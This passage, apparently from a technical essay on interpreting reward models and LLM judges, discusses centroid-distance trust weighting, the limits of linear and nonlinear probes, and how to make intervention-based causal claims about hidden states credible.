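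Huo and colleagues also group hidden states by label and measure how close a new reply's state is to the center of each group. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on the quality that the group's label describes. Using these distances to judge how far to trust each reward improved a trained model's win rate by 5.2 points on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot replies. However, the distance only describes the hidden state. Two replies can be equally close to a center and receive different rewards, so showing that the reward relies on a quality would require changing the state and measuring the effect on the reward.

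### Can a nonlinear head support a causal claim?

A linear probe reads the same direction in every hidden state, so that direction is easy to add, remove or compare with random ones. A nonlinear head has no single direction, but it can still guide an edit. In the earlier example, good replies lie on a circle of radius 2, poor replies lie on a circle of radius 1, and a head computes x² + y². The score rises fastest away from the center, so the edit moves one poor reply from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and another from (0, −1) to (0, −2). If these edits make a judge favor the replies, the radius influences its verdict.

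The removal method used on BERT would miss this influence. No linear probe can distinguish the two circles, so the method would stop without removing anything, even if the judge relied entirely on the radius. For the same reason, removing everything a linear probe can read would not show whether a model uses the information that makes a nonlinear head more accurate.

The opposite problem arises when the head, or the map used to edit the states, is too flexible. A layer can then appear to contain a quality score that controls the decision, even if the judge has not yet evaluated anything there. Suppose a very large network converts a reply's vectors at the judge's embedding layer into a quality score plus everything else needed to reconstruct them. When a researcher raises the score from 2 to 8 and converts the result back into vectors, the network returns the vectors of a different and better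 reply. The judge changes its verdict because the edit replaced the reply, and the quality score came from the network's evaluation rather than the judge's.

This argument requires only that different texts have different hidden states, which is also why the states are as informative as the text. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, a successful edit is therefore not enough to support a causal claim. Limiting the map's complexity helps, but the right limit is as unclear as it is for an evaluator head.

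Researchers can make the claim more credible by freezing the head before the intervention, keeping the edits small, and comparing them with random edits of the same size. They can also repeat the procedure at the embedding layer. If edits there control the verdict equally well, the result is no evidence that the later layer had computed preference. To test what a nonlinear head adds, they could take the direction in which its score rises fastest, remove the part it shares with the linear probe, and shift the hidden state along what remains. If this changes the model's verdict more than random shifts do, the extra information has some influence, though the model may not have used it to reach its original verdict.
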